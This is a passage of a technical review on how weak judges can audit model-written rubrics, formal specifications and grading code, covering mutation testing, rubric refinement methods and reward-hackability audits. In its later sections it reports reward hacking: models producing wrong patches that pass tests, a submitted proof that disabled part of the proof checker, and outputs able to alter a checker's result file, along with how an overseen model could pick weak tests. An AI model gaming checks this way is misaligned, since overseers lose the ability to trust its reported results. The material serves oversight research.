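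In all three cases the model turned the user's words into a list of requirements without considering whether a good response would carry them out. Better instructions can correct some of this. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had models sketch a strong answer and list likely failures before writing any criteria. With these instructions, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on the safety pairs doubled to 50.0%, but its overall accuracy rose only to 60.1%.

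A weak judge could have noticed the missing criteria for the savings question just by knowing that savings depend on interest. To notice those missing for the database question, the judge would have to know how much the two systems differ, which is the kind of knowledge a weak judge lacks.

Even with a complete rubric, the judge still reaches the wrong verdict about 15% of the time. In one case, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that one response failed to provide it, then chose that response for its better explanation. In another, the rubric required the name of a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that neither response had one and chose the response that met four of the five criteria. Both rubrics were sound, but the judge let lesser criteria outweigh an essential requirement.

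### What RubricBench can and cannot measure

The low scores in the first two columns partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs. A judge can score 38.8%, worse than a coin toss, when many of the wrong responses look better than the right ones. The same models do far better on more ordinary material. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on three broader benchmarks, where it averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. Self-written rubrics therefore helped little on the unusually hard pairs and lowered accuracy on easier ones.

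The way the test pairs were selected may also have widened the gap between models and people. Some pairs were included because model judges had reasoned badly about them, but there was no similar rule for including pairs that people found hard. The effect of a self-written rubric also varies between models. When Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on RubricBench with newer judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 56.5% to 64.4% with its own rubrics, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B fell from 63.7% to 57.6%.

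The recall figures need more caution than the accuracy figures. A model's criterion matches a human one only if both would accept and reject essentially the same responses. If an annotator wrote "suitable for elderly walkers" and the model wrote "includes rest breaks" and "avoids steep routes", neither of the model's criteria would match. The matching was also done by a model, which agreed with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200.

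"Hallucination rate" is a misleading name, because a sensible criterion that no annotator wrote counts as a hallucination. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each criterion was, from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. If those ratings are roughly right, the great majority of the models' criteria had some relevance, even though most of them matched nothing in the human rubrics. Their main defect was poor coverage. But the rater was also a model, so it may favor the kinds of criteria that models write.

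The human rubrics also have faults. For the woman in labour, the physicians' rubric awards seven points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducts ten for advising "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. The physicians may have had different techniques in mind, but a judge without medical training could hardly tell them apart. A model that reproduced both criteria would still get full credit for matching the reference.

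The benchmark's most serious limitation for oversight is that it cannot reward output that draws on knowledge its annotators lacked. For example, two programs might compare secret tags, one short like the Keyczar line, which leaks information through its running time, and the other written to take constant time. If the annotators had never heard of timing attacks, a criterion about running time would count as a hallucination. If the people who marked the better response hadn't heard of them either, they might have preferred the shorter program, and a judge that chose the safe one would lose a point.

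RubricBench therefore tests whether models name the properties that people already know to check, but a weak judge needs to be told about the properties it doesn't know to check. Models that do badly on RubricBench might still do well at that. Many of the criteria they missed concern what a user really wants, where people have an obvious advantage, whereas a model may well know more than its judge about kinds of security flaw. Still, the results show that a model can know a great deal and leave the decisive criterion off its list.

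### Learning criteria from human judgements

Sun and colleagues argue that model-written rubrics are poor because they describe good responses in general. Criteria such as clarity and completeness are relevant, but when two responses are compared, both will often meet them. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), collects criteria that separate responses of similar quality. It starts from 36,591 examples, each with a prompt and two responses, one of which people preferred. A model compares the two responses and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred one satisfies better. After removing near-duplicates, SVR keeps a bank of about a thousand criteria for all prompts.

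It then learns how much each criterion should count. Every criterion i has a general weight wᵢ, and for each prompt x it has a second weight αᵢ(x), which is zero for most of the bank. When a judge compares responses a and b, it gives each criterion a value zᵢ, which is positive if the criterion favours a and negative if it favours b. SVR chooses a if the sum

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

is positive. After a round of training, it picks out the examples that it still gets wrong or only just gets right. For each of these a model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and proposes criteria that tell the two apart. The researchers stopped after three rounds. Given a new prompt, SVR selects six criteria before it sees any response.

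With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench. The same judge scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human-written ones, so SVR closed 23.8 of the 24.1 points between them. SVR needs no human-written rubrics, but it relies on tens of thousands of human preferences. Four other judge models scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank.

This impressive result nearly closes the gap on the benchmark, but it is less clear what a judge could learn from SVR's criteria. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about five points above the self-written rubrics. With only the top criterion for each prompt, accuracy was 81.5%. Most of the improvement thus comes from the learned weights. A person can read a criterion and decide whether it is relevant, but has no comparable way to check the weight that makes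 it outweigh all the others.

SVR also rarely used its coding and science criteria. Coding and science account for nearly half of the pairs in RubricBench, yet these criteria made up only 34 of the 45,693 selections that the paper counts. SVR still got more than 82% of the pairs right in each of those fields. It must have chosen between programs mostly by criteria from other parts of the bank, many of them general ones such as accuracy and concision. Such criteria seem to be enough to predict which program people prefer, but a judge who doesn't know what to check in a program gains little from being told that it should be accurate.

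Part of the success may come from tastes shared by the people who judged SVR's training examples and those who judged Zhang and colleagues' pairs. The training examples come from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of those pairs. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of examples that shared a run of 13 words with their test sets, which deals with copied text but not with shared tastes.

SVR's decisions also differ from those the human rubrics lead to. On 26.8% of the pairs, one was right and the other wrong. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished, and SVR ranked a list of suggestions above the revised text because its bank had no criterion for whether the response had done the task. In another, a user pasted 29 numbers without saying what they were, and SVR ranked a confident calculation above a question about what the user wanted, the same mistake as in the savings case.

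Dhole and Agichtein's method, RubricRAG, makes more direct use of human expertise. It searches a collection for questions similar to the new one and shows the model their human-written rubrics, 20 at a time in the medical tests. Dhole and Agichtein scored physicians' answers to 300 questions twice, once with generated rubrics and once with physicians' rubrics, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. The correlation was 0.426 when Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, 0.466 when it also saw rubrics for random questions, and 0.545 when it saw rubrics for similar questions.

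That improvement is about a fifth of the distance from the starting point to perfect agreement. The share of human criteria with no close counterpart in the generated rubric fell from 56.4% to 41.2%. The new rubrics were also more repetitive, for example rewarding advice to transfer the patient and separately penalising its absence, which counts the same point twice. RubricRAG needs a stock of expert rubrics for similar questions, so it helps least on tasks that no expert has yet learned to judge.

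### Refining a rubric without human labels

Methods that use no human labels are closer to the situation of a judge who has no experts to ask. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RubricArmor, in which a model attacks its own rubric. It is designed to stop models in training from earning high scores with poor responses. The method starts with an ordinary rubric written from the prompt, and an attacker then writes a bad response meant to satisfy every criterion. If the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, the attacker can write that Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia.

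A verifier confirms that the bad response gets full marks under the rubric, and a separate quality judge confirms that its defect is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row bring no change.

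Across nine sets of response pairs, average accuracy at picking the better response was 77.1% with the revised rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the initial ones. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark. The improvement depended heavily on which model wrote them. On that benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1's. RubricBench was not among the nine sets, so it is unclear how much of the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics the method would close.

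These gains seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeated revision achieves nothing. A further experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why the results differ. When the attacker only described possible defects and did not write a response that had them, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no revision. The verifier and the quality judge can test a written response, and many imagined defects may fail such a test.

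A written attack also helps a human auditor, because a bad response with full marks shows what the rubric misses, just as the empty list exposed the faulty Dafny specification. But someone must recognise that the response is bad. In RubricArmor, one model plays every role except the verifier. If that model doesn't know about timing attacks, it won't write a response that exploits a rubric's failure to mention them, or object to one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric.

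Tkachenko and colleagues use differences between models as a substitute for human preferences. Their pipeline, Rubricon, collects several responses from a stronger model and a few from a weaker one. For each proposed criterion c it calculates

e(c) = pass rate of the stronger model − pass rate of the weaker model.

Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average e(c). It fills gaps with criteria from the other drafts and from a fresh reading of the prompt. Like RubricArmor, it has models write responses that expose weaknesses in the rubric. Finally, it deletes criteria with e(c) below −0.10 and those that a model judges an evasive or weak response could satisfy.

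Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's scores agree with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival generator's scores do. They measure agreement by rank correlation, as Dhole and Agichtein do. The figure compares Rubricon with other automatic methods and does not measure how far its scores remain from the experts'. Rubricon needs no human labels, though it can use experts' notes or model answers where they exist.

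The pruning rule depends on the stronger model giving the better responses. This is usually true, but relying on it is risky when the stronger model is the one being overseen. Suppose the stronger model is so fluent that four of its five answers to the database question claim to cover every case, while two of the weaker model's three answers admit that they do not. The criterion "admits that the converter is incomplete" then has an e(c) of 1/5 − 2/3, or about −0.47. Rubricon would delete this criterion, even though the human verdict depended on it.

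## Measuring what a formal specification leaves out

RubricBench measures a rubric's coverage by comparing it with a human-written one, so a model gets no credit for a criterion that people missed. A formal specification can be tested more directly, because a computer can check whether it rejects a wrong program or a wrong result. The share of wrong programs it rejects is a rough measure of its coverage.

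### Preconditions and postconditions

Besides a precondition, which limits the inputs a function has to handle, a formal specification usually has a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result for those inputs. A verifier such as OpenJML, which checks Java programs, tries to prove that

for every input x, if Pre(x) is true, then Post(x, f(x)) is true,

where f(x) is the function's result. A successful proof covers every possible input, which tests rarely can.

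The proof is worth little if either condition is badly chosen. If the postcondition is "true", every result satisfies it, so a function that returns nonsense passes. If no input meets the precondition, any function passes, because the proof has no inputs to cover.

Both faults are common. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 OpenJML-verified specifications for Java functions, written by language models and two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group were the original program with no specification at all. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest success rate, 94.2% on a set of 120 functions. It proposes conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition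 excluded every valid input.

### One specification, two opposite repairs

Misu and colleagues' main example is changeCase, the case-swapping function mentioned earlier, which returns any character other than a letter unchanged. In its model-written specification, the precondition requires the input to lie between "A" and "z" in the computer's ordering of characters. The postcondition requires that if the input is a lowercase letter, the result is a capital letter. OpenJML proves that the function meets this specification, but the specification also allows many wrong results:

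| Input | Result | Is the result right? | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | B | Yes | Accepts |
| b | Q | No | Accepts |
| b | 7 | No | Rejects |
| B | 7 | No | Accepts |
| + | 7 | No | Accepts |

The postcondition allows any of 26 capitals for each lowercase letter, though only one is right, and any result for a capital letter. The specification also allows any result for "+", because the precondition wrongly excludes it.

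The postcondition needs to be stricter, so that "b" can only become "B", and the precondition needs to be looser, so that it allows every character. Someone who knew only that the specification was too weak might add a condition to the precondition, which would weaken the specification further.

### Counting rejected mutants

Mutation testing looks for gaps like these automatically. A tool starts with a program that meets its specification and makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a deleted statement. The verifier then checks each mutant against the original specification. If the proof fails, the specification has rejected the mutant, but if it succeeds, the mutant has survived, which may point to a gap.

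An altered comparison could make one mutant of changeCase return "z" unchanged. The model's specification would reject this mutant, since "z" is not a capital. A similar change could make another mutant return "Z" unchanged, and that mutant would survive because the postcondition doesn't limit the results for capitals.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. For example, changeCase begins by storing a space in a variable that it always overwrites before returning. A mutant that stores a different character there gives the same results as before. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and a correct specification should accept it. The score therefore leaves equivalent mutants out:

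score = rejected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Equivalent mutants are hard to find because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so some usually stay in the count and lower the score.

For changeCase, Misu and colleagues used 33 mutants, two of them equivalent to the original code. An exact specification rejected all 31 that it should, or 94% of the total. The model's specification rejected 36%. An empty specification should have scored zero but got 9%, because OpenJML could not prove a range check in some mutants, and any failed proof counted as a rejection. Removing the faulty precondition raised the score for the model's specification only to 39%, and that gain also came from a failed range check. A single score of this kind does not show which part of the specification needs repair.

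### How far the scores can be trusted

The measure that Misu and colleagues applied to changeCase comes from FormalBench, a set of 700 Java programs. Le-Cong, Le and Murray used the set in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) to test how well models write specifications. To validate the measure, they asked people to label 20 model-written specifications as complete or incomplete. The eight labelled complete had an average score of 0.91, and the 12 labelled incomplete averaged 0.77. The measure's agreement with the human labels was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

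This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the two groups overlap. The standard deviation among the incomplete specifications was 0.19, so a specification that scores 0.85 could easily belong to either group. The measure also applies only to specifications that the verifier has accepted. CodeLlama-34B scored 100%, but only 0.1% of its specifications passed verification, or about one program out of 700.

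Misu and colleagues compared the same measure with two doctoral students' ratings of completeness and found a correlation of 0.72 on the 55 specifications that it scored. Only 27% of the rejections it counted came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant's behaviour. In 32% the verifier ran out of time, and in the rest some other part of the proof failed. The measure can apparently put specifications in roughly the right order even though many of its individual rejections are weak evidence of completeness.

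Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied mutation testing on a larger scale. Their tool made 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and they left out any that were invalid or on which the verifier ran out of time. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. To find out why the others survived, one person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files:

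| What the surviving mutant turned out to be | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Unclear | 50 | 18% |

The 82% average probably understates how good the specifications were, because the count included equivalent mutants. If a specification rejects 82 of 100 mutants and 10 of the 18 survivors are equivalent, its corrected score is 82/90, or 91%.

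Equivalent mutants can be rare overall and still make up most of the survivors. After filtering out equivalent mutants, Le-Cong and colleagues found only three left among 232 mutants of 20 programs. But as a specification improves, it rejects more of the other mutants and none of the equivalent ones, so the equivalent ones make up a larger share of the survivors. Someone auditing a good specification will therefore spend much of their time on harmless mutants.

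The 77 revealing survivors came from five weak specifications. One had the same "if" fault as the Dafny specification for shared elements and accepted a program that always returned an empty list. Another, for inserting a value into a search tree (a structure that keeps values in order), required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a program that did nothing would pass. Both gaps are easy to understand once someone has seen the mutant.

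### Altering results instead of programs

Misu and colleagues' own tool, Spec-Harness, avoids equivalent mutants by altering results rather than programs. It runs a reference program on test inputs to get the correct results, and normally scores a specification on five of these input-result pairs. It then changes each result in up to five ways, such as adding one to a number. The verifier must prove that the specification rejects each altered result, so a timeout no longer counts as a rejection.

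Spec-Harness reports four scores. Two measure how often the postcondition accepts correct results and how often it rejects altered ones. The other two measure how often the precondition admits valid inputs and how often it excludes inputs on which the program fails. A specification like the one for changeCase would score low on rejecting altered results and admitting valid inputs, so its writer would know to tighten the postcondition and loosen the precondition.

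Of the verified specifications, 65.2% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct results, but only 35.6% also rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones. Meeting both thresholds is a rough guide to quality, since it matched the two students' overall judgement on only 67 of 100 specifications. The scores still helped the coding agent Codex. When it could consult them while it worked, it met both thresholds on unseen tests for 75% of functions on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on another, up from 25%.

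*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses wrong results to train models. One of its examples is a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. A stronger one also requires the result to be an element of the list. Neither specification limits the result for an empty list.

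| Input | Wrong result | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [ ] | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The verifier accepts both specifications, so training on its verdict alone would reward them equally. SpecRL gives a verified specification

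reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (wrong results rejected / all wrong results).

The weak specification therefore gets a reward of 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. With this reward, a model with seven billion parameters improved on a benchmark it had not trained on. The share of its specifications that passed verification rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%, and the average share of wrong results rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. Both figures are still low, although the benchmark consists of long programs from programming contests.

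Another experiment shows why the proof is still necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed verification from the reward for a smaller model, its specifications rejected more wrong results (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer of the specifications passed verification than before training.

All of these scores also depend on the reference program. Huang and colleagues call a specification complete if it allows only behaviour that the program can produce. If the program has a bug, a complete specification describes the bug, and a mutant that happens to fix it counts as wrong. A specification can also lose points for allowing reasonable freedom. If a user doesn't care about the order of a function's results, a specification that allows any order is right for that user, but it is penalised for accepting orders that the program never produces. So when a strong model has written both the program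 and its specification, a high score shows that the two match closely, but not that either does what the user wanted.

### Trying a second kind of mutant

A specification that rejects every mutant in one set may still accept some in another. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested this on 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects. They made some mutants with fixed rules and had GPT-4o-mini make others by rewriting single lines to introduce a defect. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if the original program satisfied it on all its tests, and as complete if it also rejected every mutant. On a single attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct postconditions 62.9% of the time and complete ones 20.7% of the time, compared with 48.3% and 25.5% for GPT-5.

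One of the functions calculates the distance between two points. Claude's postconditions correctly required the result to be a decimal number, at least zero, and equal to zero exactly when the points are the same. But a mutant that adds one to the sum of squares whenever the points differ also satisfies these conditions. For the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), the mutant returns √26, or about 5.1, instead of 5. GPT-5's postconditions included the distance formula itself and rejected the mutant.

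Zhang and Zhai then tested the postconditions that had rejected every mutant of one kind against mutants of the other kind. In the cases they highlight, about a fifth failed to reject all the new mutants. For postconditions tested first on fixed-rule mutants, the average failure rate across models was 16% to 31%, depending on the programming language and on whether the models had seen the code, its description or both. For those tested first on model-made mutants, it was 7% to 21%. Two weaker models account for much of the upper end of these ranges, but GPT-5's postconditions also failed in 4% to 19% of cases.

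Zhang and Zhai regard their measure as stable because adding more mutants eventually makes little difference. With a random tenth of the mutants, 33.1% of GPT-5's attempts counted as complete. This fell to 26.2% with 80% of the mutants and 25.5% with all of them. However, the added mutants were of kinds already in the sample, so the score may still drop if someone adds mutants based on another kind of mistake. When Zhang and Zhai removed every model-made mutant, the share of Claude's postconditions that counted as complete rose from 20.7% to 29.4%.

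Each mutant contains a kind of error that a person thought of or a model generated. Amaral and colleagues widened the range of mutants by reading 1,475 changes to Dafny projects that looked like bug fixes and turning recurring mistakes into ten new mutation rules. This is a sensible way to find realistic errors, but it only finds those that somebody has already noticed and fixed.

### Could a mutation score reveal a missing timing property?

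Suppose the reference program compares secret tags in constant time, but its specification requires only the right answer. If a mutant stops at the first mismatch, as Keyczar did, a good measure of coverage should count the mutant as wrong and lower the specification's score for accepting it.

None of the methods above would do so. Huang and colleagues treat a specification as a set of allowed pairs of inputs and results, and the two programs produce the same pairs. SpecRL and Spec-Harness alter results, so they cannot represent a program that gives the right result but reveals information through its running time. PostcondBench discards any mutant that passes all the original tests, as this program would.

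A tool like MutDafny, which alters the program itself, could in principle produce such a mutant, and it would appear among the survivors. But a reviewer who had never heard of timing attacks would see that the mutant always gives the right answer and label it equivalent. The formula would remove it from the count, and the specification could score 100%. Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on which behaviour matters, which the weak judge doesn't know.

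Someone could expose the gap by having the program report how many bytes it has read and treating that number as part of the result. The early-stopping mutant would then give a different result from the original, and a specification that accepted it would lose points. But nobody would think to count the bytes unless they already suspected that timing mattered.

A measurement may leave out behaviour that a specification language cannot easily describe. Zhang and Zhai removed 87 of the 297 Python functions they had sampled, 45 of them because of limits in the specification tools, including trouble with programs that do several things at once. They had good practical reasons, but a score from the remaining functions does not cover such behaviour.

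### When a strong model makes the mutants

A weak judge can learn more from one surviving mutant than from a high score. If a strong model produces an example where changeCase turns "b" into "Q", the verifier can confirm that the specification allows it, and the judge only has to recognise that "Q" is wrong. The judge doesn't need to trust the model, because the example can be checked on its own.

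If the score is high, the judge can rerun the verifier to confirm that the specification rejects each mutant, but has to trust the model to have chosen mutants that would expose gaps in the specification. For example, the model could offer 20 versions of changeCase that turn lowercase letters into digits or punctuation marks. The faulty specification would reject all 20 and score 100%, but it would still accept "Q" as the output for "b".

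An honest model could make the same poor choice because it failed to think of a better test. In SpecRL, DeepSeek-V3 proposes the wrong results, and GPT-5.1 looks for weaknesses in the specification that they miss and decides when the set is adequate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high rejection rate may mean either that the specification is accurate or that the tests missed its faults. A second model reduces the risk of missed faults, but the judge then relies on that model to decide whether the tests are good enough.

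The judge could choose wrong results at random, without relying on any model. However, a Java character has 65,536 possible values, and for the input "b" the faulty specification accepts only 25 of the 65,535 wrong ones. If the judge tried 1,000 random wrong results for that input, the chance that the specification would reject them all, and the judge would miss the fault, is (1 − 25/65,535)^1,000, or about 68%. Anyone who thought of trying another capital letter would find the fault at once.

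Mutants made by the fixed rules of a public tool are a useful compromise because the strong model can't choose them and the judge can generate them without knowing how the program might fail. Since model-made mutants exposed gaps that fixed-rule mutants had missed, the judge should use both kinds but score them separately. In a combined score, many easy mutants from the model could hide the fixed-rule mutants that survived.

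## Auditing checking code written by models

A strong model can also write the verifier itself. In programming, this is usually a test suite, which runs a program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For other work, it may be a script that grades a file of results, or several small functions that each check one property. Mutation testing can find gaps in checking code, as it can in a formal specification. But checking code can also contain bugs, and the output being checked may be able to interfere with it.

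### Three faults

Suppose the judge wants a function that compares secret tags, as in Keyczar, and settles on three properties. A strong model then writes a program to check them:

| Required property | What the checking code does | A bad function that would pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the right tag and no other | Tries the right tag and 1,000 random ones | One that compares only the first eight bytes |
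| Takes the same time wherever the mismatch falls | Times tags that all differ in the first byte | One that stops at the first mismatch |
| Never writes the secret key to a log file | Nothing | One that logs the key |

The code never checks the property in the last row, and it checks the other two wrongly. A random tag matches the first eight bytes of the correct tag about once in 2^64 tries, so 1,000 random tags will not expose a function that ignores the other eight. The timing test uses only tags that first differ from the correct tag at the same position, so even the Keyczar line would take about the same time for all of them.

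An output may also be able to make the checking code report success, a fault that no table of properties would show. For example, if the function under test can change the file where the checker records its results, it can pass without having any of the three properties. To find this fault, the judge has to look at what the output can access while it runs.

All three faults occur in practice. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a grader for a scientific task that read only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table of results, so it gave full marks even when the locations that the task asked for were missing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a mathematics checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01% would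 have this effect. In another of Rajan's cases, a submitted proof passed after switching off part of the proof checker. A wrong check can also reject good outputs.

### An audit step by step

The judge first matches each required property with the lines of code that test it, as in the table above. The strong model can do this matching, because the judge can look up each line the model cites. If a property has no matching lines, the code never checks it. The judge should also look for code that tests something nobody required, as some of the tests in SWE-Bench Pro did.

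The list shows that a test exists but not that it works, so the judge runs the checker on outputs whose correct verdict is known. The correct outputs should include different designs, such as the tag comparison that hashes both tags again, which an overly strict timing test would reject. Each incorrect output should lack only one required property. If a function both logs the key and stops comparing early, a rejection does not show which test caught it.

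The judge also has to check that the known-wrong outputs are actually wrong. Rajan used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Each task comes with a bug report, a reference fix and tests that a model's patch, or change to the code, must pass. Rajan asked a model to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. When the model could not see the reference fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed matched it except for trivial differences. Those 28 were correct, so counting them as false acceptances would have overstated how often the tests accepted wrong patches.

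The audit itself can go wrong without anyone noticing. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the program, then ran the tests without reporting an error, so it tested a different patch from the one the model had written. Rajan's later scripts stop if any part of a patch does not apply.

For the third step, the judge has someone else, or a different model, write a second checker without seeing the first, then compares the two checkers' verdicts on many outputs. This especially helps a weak judge because the outputs need no labels. Even checkers that should agree can differ widely. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of the same mathematics library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of a set of answers, all of them equivalent to the correct one. But two checkers may agree only because their writers made the same mistake.

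The last step is to inspect the disagreements. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and then been used to train a coding model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short programs to compare each patch with the reference fix. On inputs described in the bug report, 169 patches behaved differently from the fix. A model then reviewed these patches and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 to be harmlessly different and 18 to be unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. A disagreement can therefore point to a fault in the output, in either checker or in the reference.

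A second model reviewer agreed that 56 of the 60 patches the first had rejected were wrong, but it also rejected 32 others. The share of wrong patches is therefore between 6.4%, counting only those both models rejected, and 10.5%, counting those either rejected. No person labelled any of these cases. Running the programs had shown that the patches behaved differently, but a judge who could not tell a wrong fix from a harmless difference would have to rely on the models to decide which patches were wrong.

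### What it means if every wrong output fails

Suppose a checker rejects every one of n known-wrong outputs. It may still accept others, but there is a limit to how often it is likely to do so. If it accepts a share p of all wrong outputs, the chance that it rejects n of them in a row, each drawn independently at random, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

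(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a checker rejects all n outputs in a set known to be wrong, the judge can be 95% confident that the checker's false-acceptance rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. With 300 wrong outputs the limit is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If the checker accepts one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The same calculation with known-good outputs gives a limit on the false-rejection rate.

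The limit applies only to the kinds of error sampled. If 150 of the 300 functions accept wrong tags and the other 150 leak information through their timing, the limit for each kind is 2%. The result gives no limit for functions that log the key, because the sample contained none.

Rajan audited Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose graders score scientific results. A model had up to an hour per task to find a way to pass without doing the work, and it found none on the 61 tasks it finished. By the formula, it would succeed on fewer than about 5% of similar tasks. But Rajan also corrupted the reference results for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as rescaling them, adding noise or shuffling the rows. Five of the 40 graders (12.5%) accepted results that were clearly wrong.

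None of Rajan's attacks had exposed any of those five graders. The attacking model looked for shortcuts, while the spoiled results revealed tolerances that were too wide and parts of the output that the graders never read. Testing graders with spoiled results needs no language model, so a weak judge could do it. But this test used only 780 spoiled results, about 20 per task. If a grader rejects all 20, that shows with 95% confidence only that it accepts less than about 14% of such results.

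Rajan repaired four of the five graders. The test showed the judge that the fifth accepts a map of a physical quantity even when every value has been multiplied by 1.34. Only a specialist can decide whether this is a fault, because it depends on how far a sound method may underestimate the quantity.

A false-acceptance rate also depends on which model writes the wrong outputs. On the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Some of these patches may be legitimate alternatives. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report are counted, the figures are 8.2% and 21.8%. Either way, the stronger model found weaknesses in the same tests more than twice as often, so an audit that uses a weak model's mistakes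 may greatly underestimate how often the checker would accept a stronger model's mistakes.

### Tests that reject the right answer

When an audit finds a wrong output that passes, a model can write a test to reject it, but adding that test to the suite may cause correct work to be rejected too. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran each one on the reference fix, which should pass. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Six of the defective tests that Rajan examined had ordinary mistakes, such as loading a file from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

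A language model was a poor substitute for running the tests. Rajan used a model to judge whether each new test would block the wrong patch it was written for. Of the 61 yes answers that could be checked by running the test, 31 were correct. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference fix and 16 passed on both patches, so they did not block the wrong one. In one run, the model judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

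The difference has already misled readers. Gupta and Joshi report that the method repaired nine of 11 tasks, but that figure comes from the first version of Rajan's paper. It relied on the model's verdicts, and Rajan has since replaced it.

The 61.9% figure comes from one model's attempts at a small number of tasks, before anyone had filtered the tests, so it should not be read as the defect rate of model-written tests in general. The method worked much better once Rajan kept only tests that the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed. Of 324 wrong patches in a larger set of training data, 290 ended up with such a test. Running a test on both patches takes little effort and doesn't require knowing why the wrong one is wrong. But the judge needs a reference fix, and a task that only the strong model can do may not have a trustworthy one.

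Gupta and Joshi find that programs that compare a final answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as verifiers err mostly by accepting wrong ones. In one study they cite, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as a model trained to score mathematics that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A judge therefore needs to test any new checker with both good and bad outputs.

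### Learning checks from labelled mistakes

Known-good and known-wrong outputs can also help a model write better checking code. The system in *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with model outputs, each labelled right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions that each return true or false. In the simplest case, a set accepts an output only if all its functions return true.

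The system then repeats a loop. It runs a set on the labelled outputs and collects its false acceptances and false rejections. A critic, which is a call to the same language model, sees the code and up to ten examples of each error. It describes the loopholes and excessive restrictions behind them and suggests changes. Another call writes up to three revised sets. The system scores these and chooses a set to work on next by the highest value of

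F1 + α × exploration − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility.

F1 measures how well the verdicts match the labels. The exploration term favours sets that the system has rarely revised. Feasibility is 1 if a set correctly classifies more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. After 20 rounds, the system returns the best set it has found, which had between one and six functions in these experiments.

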